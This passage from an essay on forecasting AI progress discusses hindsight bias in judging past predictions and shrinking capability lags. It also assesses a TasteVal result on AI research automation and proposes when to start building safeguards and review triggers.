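Lists fixed in advance are a better guide. Alexander scored 32 milestones from a 2016 survey and Prieto scored 69 questions from a tournament, whether or not the results were interesting. Most of the wrong forecasts on these lists were off by years, some too early and others too late. The table of famous cases therefore probably exaggerates how wrong forecasters usually are, much as Muehlhauser found that later writers exaggerated the early hype. But the lists cover periods too short to reveal an error of forty years.

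Hindsight is a more serious problem for the six tests. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 patterns of answers, and the table has only nine cases outside the four later fields, so someone could very likely find six questions that fit those nine. The four later fields don't provide an independent check either, because anyone who applies the tests now already knows what happened. For example, it is easy to call the perceptron's method "general" after seeing what later neural networks can do.

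Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a forecast only on what people knew when it was made. They add that people unconsciously revise their memories of what they predicted. Their study of the inventor Ray Kurzweil shows how much the choice of judge matters. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about the year 2009, and 42% of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true", a decent record for specific forecasts ten years ahead. Kurzweil's own review counted 102 out of 108 as correct. The remedy is to write a forecast down beforehand, with a date and a measure, and let somebody else score it.

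Older cases may also be the wrong guide if lags are getting shorter, but the table is weak evidence of that. Every completed lag in it is at least 13 years for successes before 2012 and 4 years or less for later ones. The recent lags were bound to be short, because a success from 2019 cannot yet have a lag of more than about seven years, and a recent success that will take 30 years has no lag to report.

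Forecasts with fixed dates avoid this problem, and they suggest that something has changed, since the misses in the 2022 survey of AI researchers all came from expecting progress too late. Planned Obsolescence also concludes that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Nearly all of this evidence concerns work done on a computer, and much of it concerns work that a program can check. For cyberattack and AI research, planners should assume lags of months or a few years. The one large biology trial does not support assuming the same for laboratory work, but it is too small and too old to be strong evidence of a long lag.

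### A current win, and when to prepare

Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's scores on eight research tasks in TasteVal while using less than half as much computation. This result is a useful case because faster AI research could bring other dangerous capabilities closer.

The result does well on several of the tests. The model is general-purpose, and the tasks were new and remain unpublished, so it is very unlikely to have memorised them. A program scores each attempt after experiments on a single chip, so checking takes fairly little compute. The efficiency multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, which is a steep trend, but one year of data is a weak basis for extrapolating it.

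The TasteVal result does less well on reliability and on harder conditions. The multiplier has a wide margin of error, and hiding the scoring rule roughly halved the multiplier for two earlier models. The separating step is also untested, because Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as including the ability to pick interesting problems, but TasteVal supplies the problem. No one has run the comparison on the thousands of chips that a leading company uses, either.

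The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can already make small, well-defined experiments cheaper, but only moderate evidence that AI research will soon speed itself up without limit. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems defensible for the second claim, which would raise a 20% estimate of it happening within two years to 33%. A ratio of 3 or more would need evidence at a larger scale.

The most useful next test would be to repeat the comparison on 100 chips with the scoring rule hidden. At 40 hours per run, this would take 4,000 chip-hours instead of 40, which is little compute for a company that trains leading models. Researchers could also let the model choose its own problems and have experts rate the choices without knowing whether a person or a model made them. Each run should be repeated so that a lucky result isn't mistaken for a trend.

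When to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes. If a capability becomes dangerous at level D, doubles every d months, and takes T months to prepare for, then work has to start at level D/2^(T/d). Suppose, for illustration, that a multiplier of 10 would be dangerous and that safeguards take a year to build. If the multiplier doubles every three months, preparation should start at 10/16, or about 0.6, which Opus 5.5 has already passed. At the older rate of doubling every 14 months, preparation could wait until the multiplier reaches about 5.5.

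Nobody yet knows which rate will hold, so it makes sense to start now on measures that are cheap but slow to build, such as independent measurement of how much AI research is automated and government staff trained to interpret the results. Sarma and colleagues recommend these measures because they are useful whether timelines are long or short. They also propose reassessing long-timeline assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against tripwires that set off a fixed response, because the right threshold is hard to choose in advance and people will still argue about what it means when a model crosses it.

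A trigger should therefore start a review with a deadline. A reasonable trigger here would be two successive models achieving multipliers above 2 on 100 chips with the scoring rule hidden. Reviewers would decide whether to take expensive measures, such as tightening security around the models or slowing the pace of training. If the multiplier fell below 1 at that scale, the single-chip result would apply mainly to small experiments, and most of the increase from 20% to 33% should be reversed.
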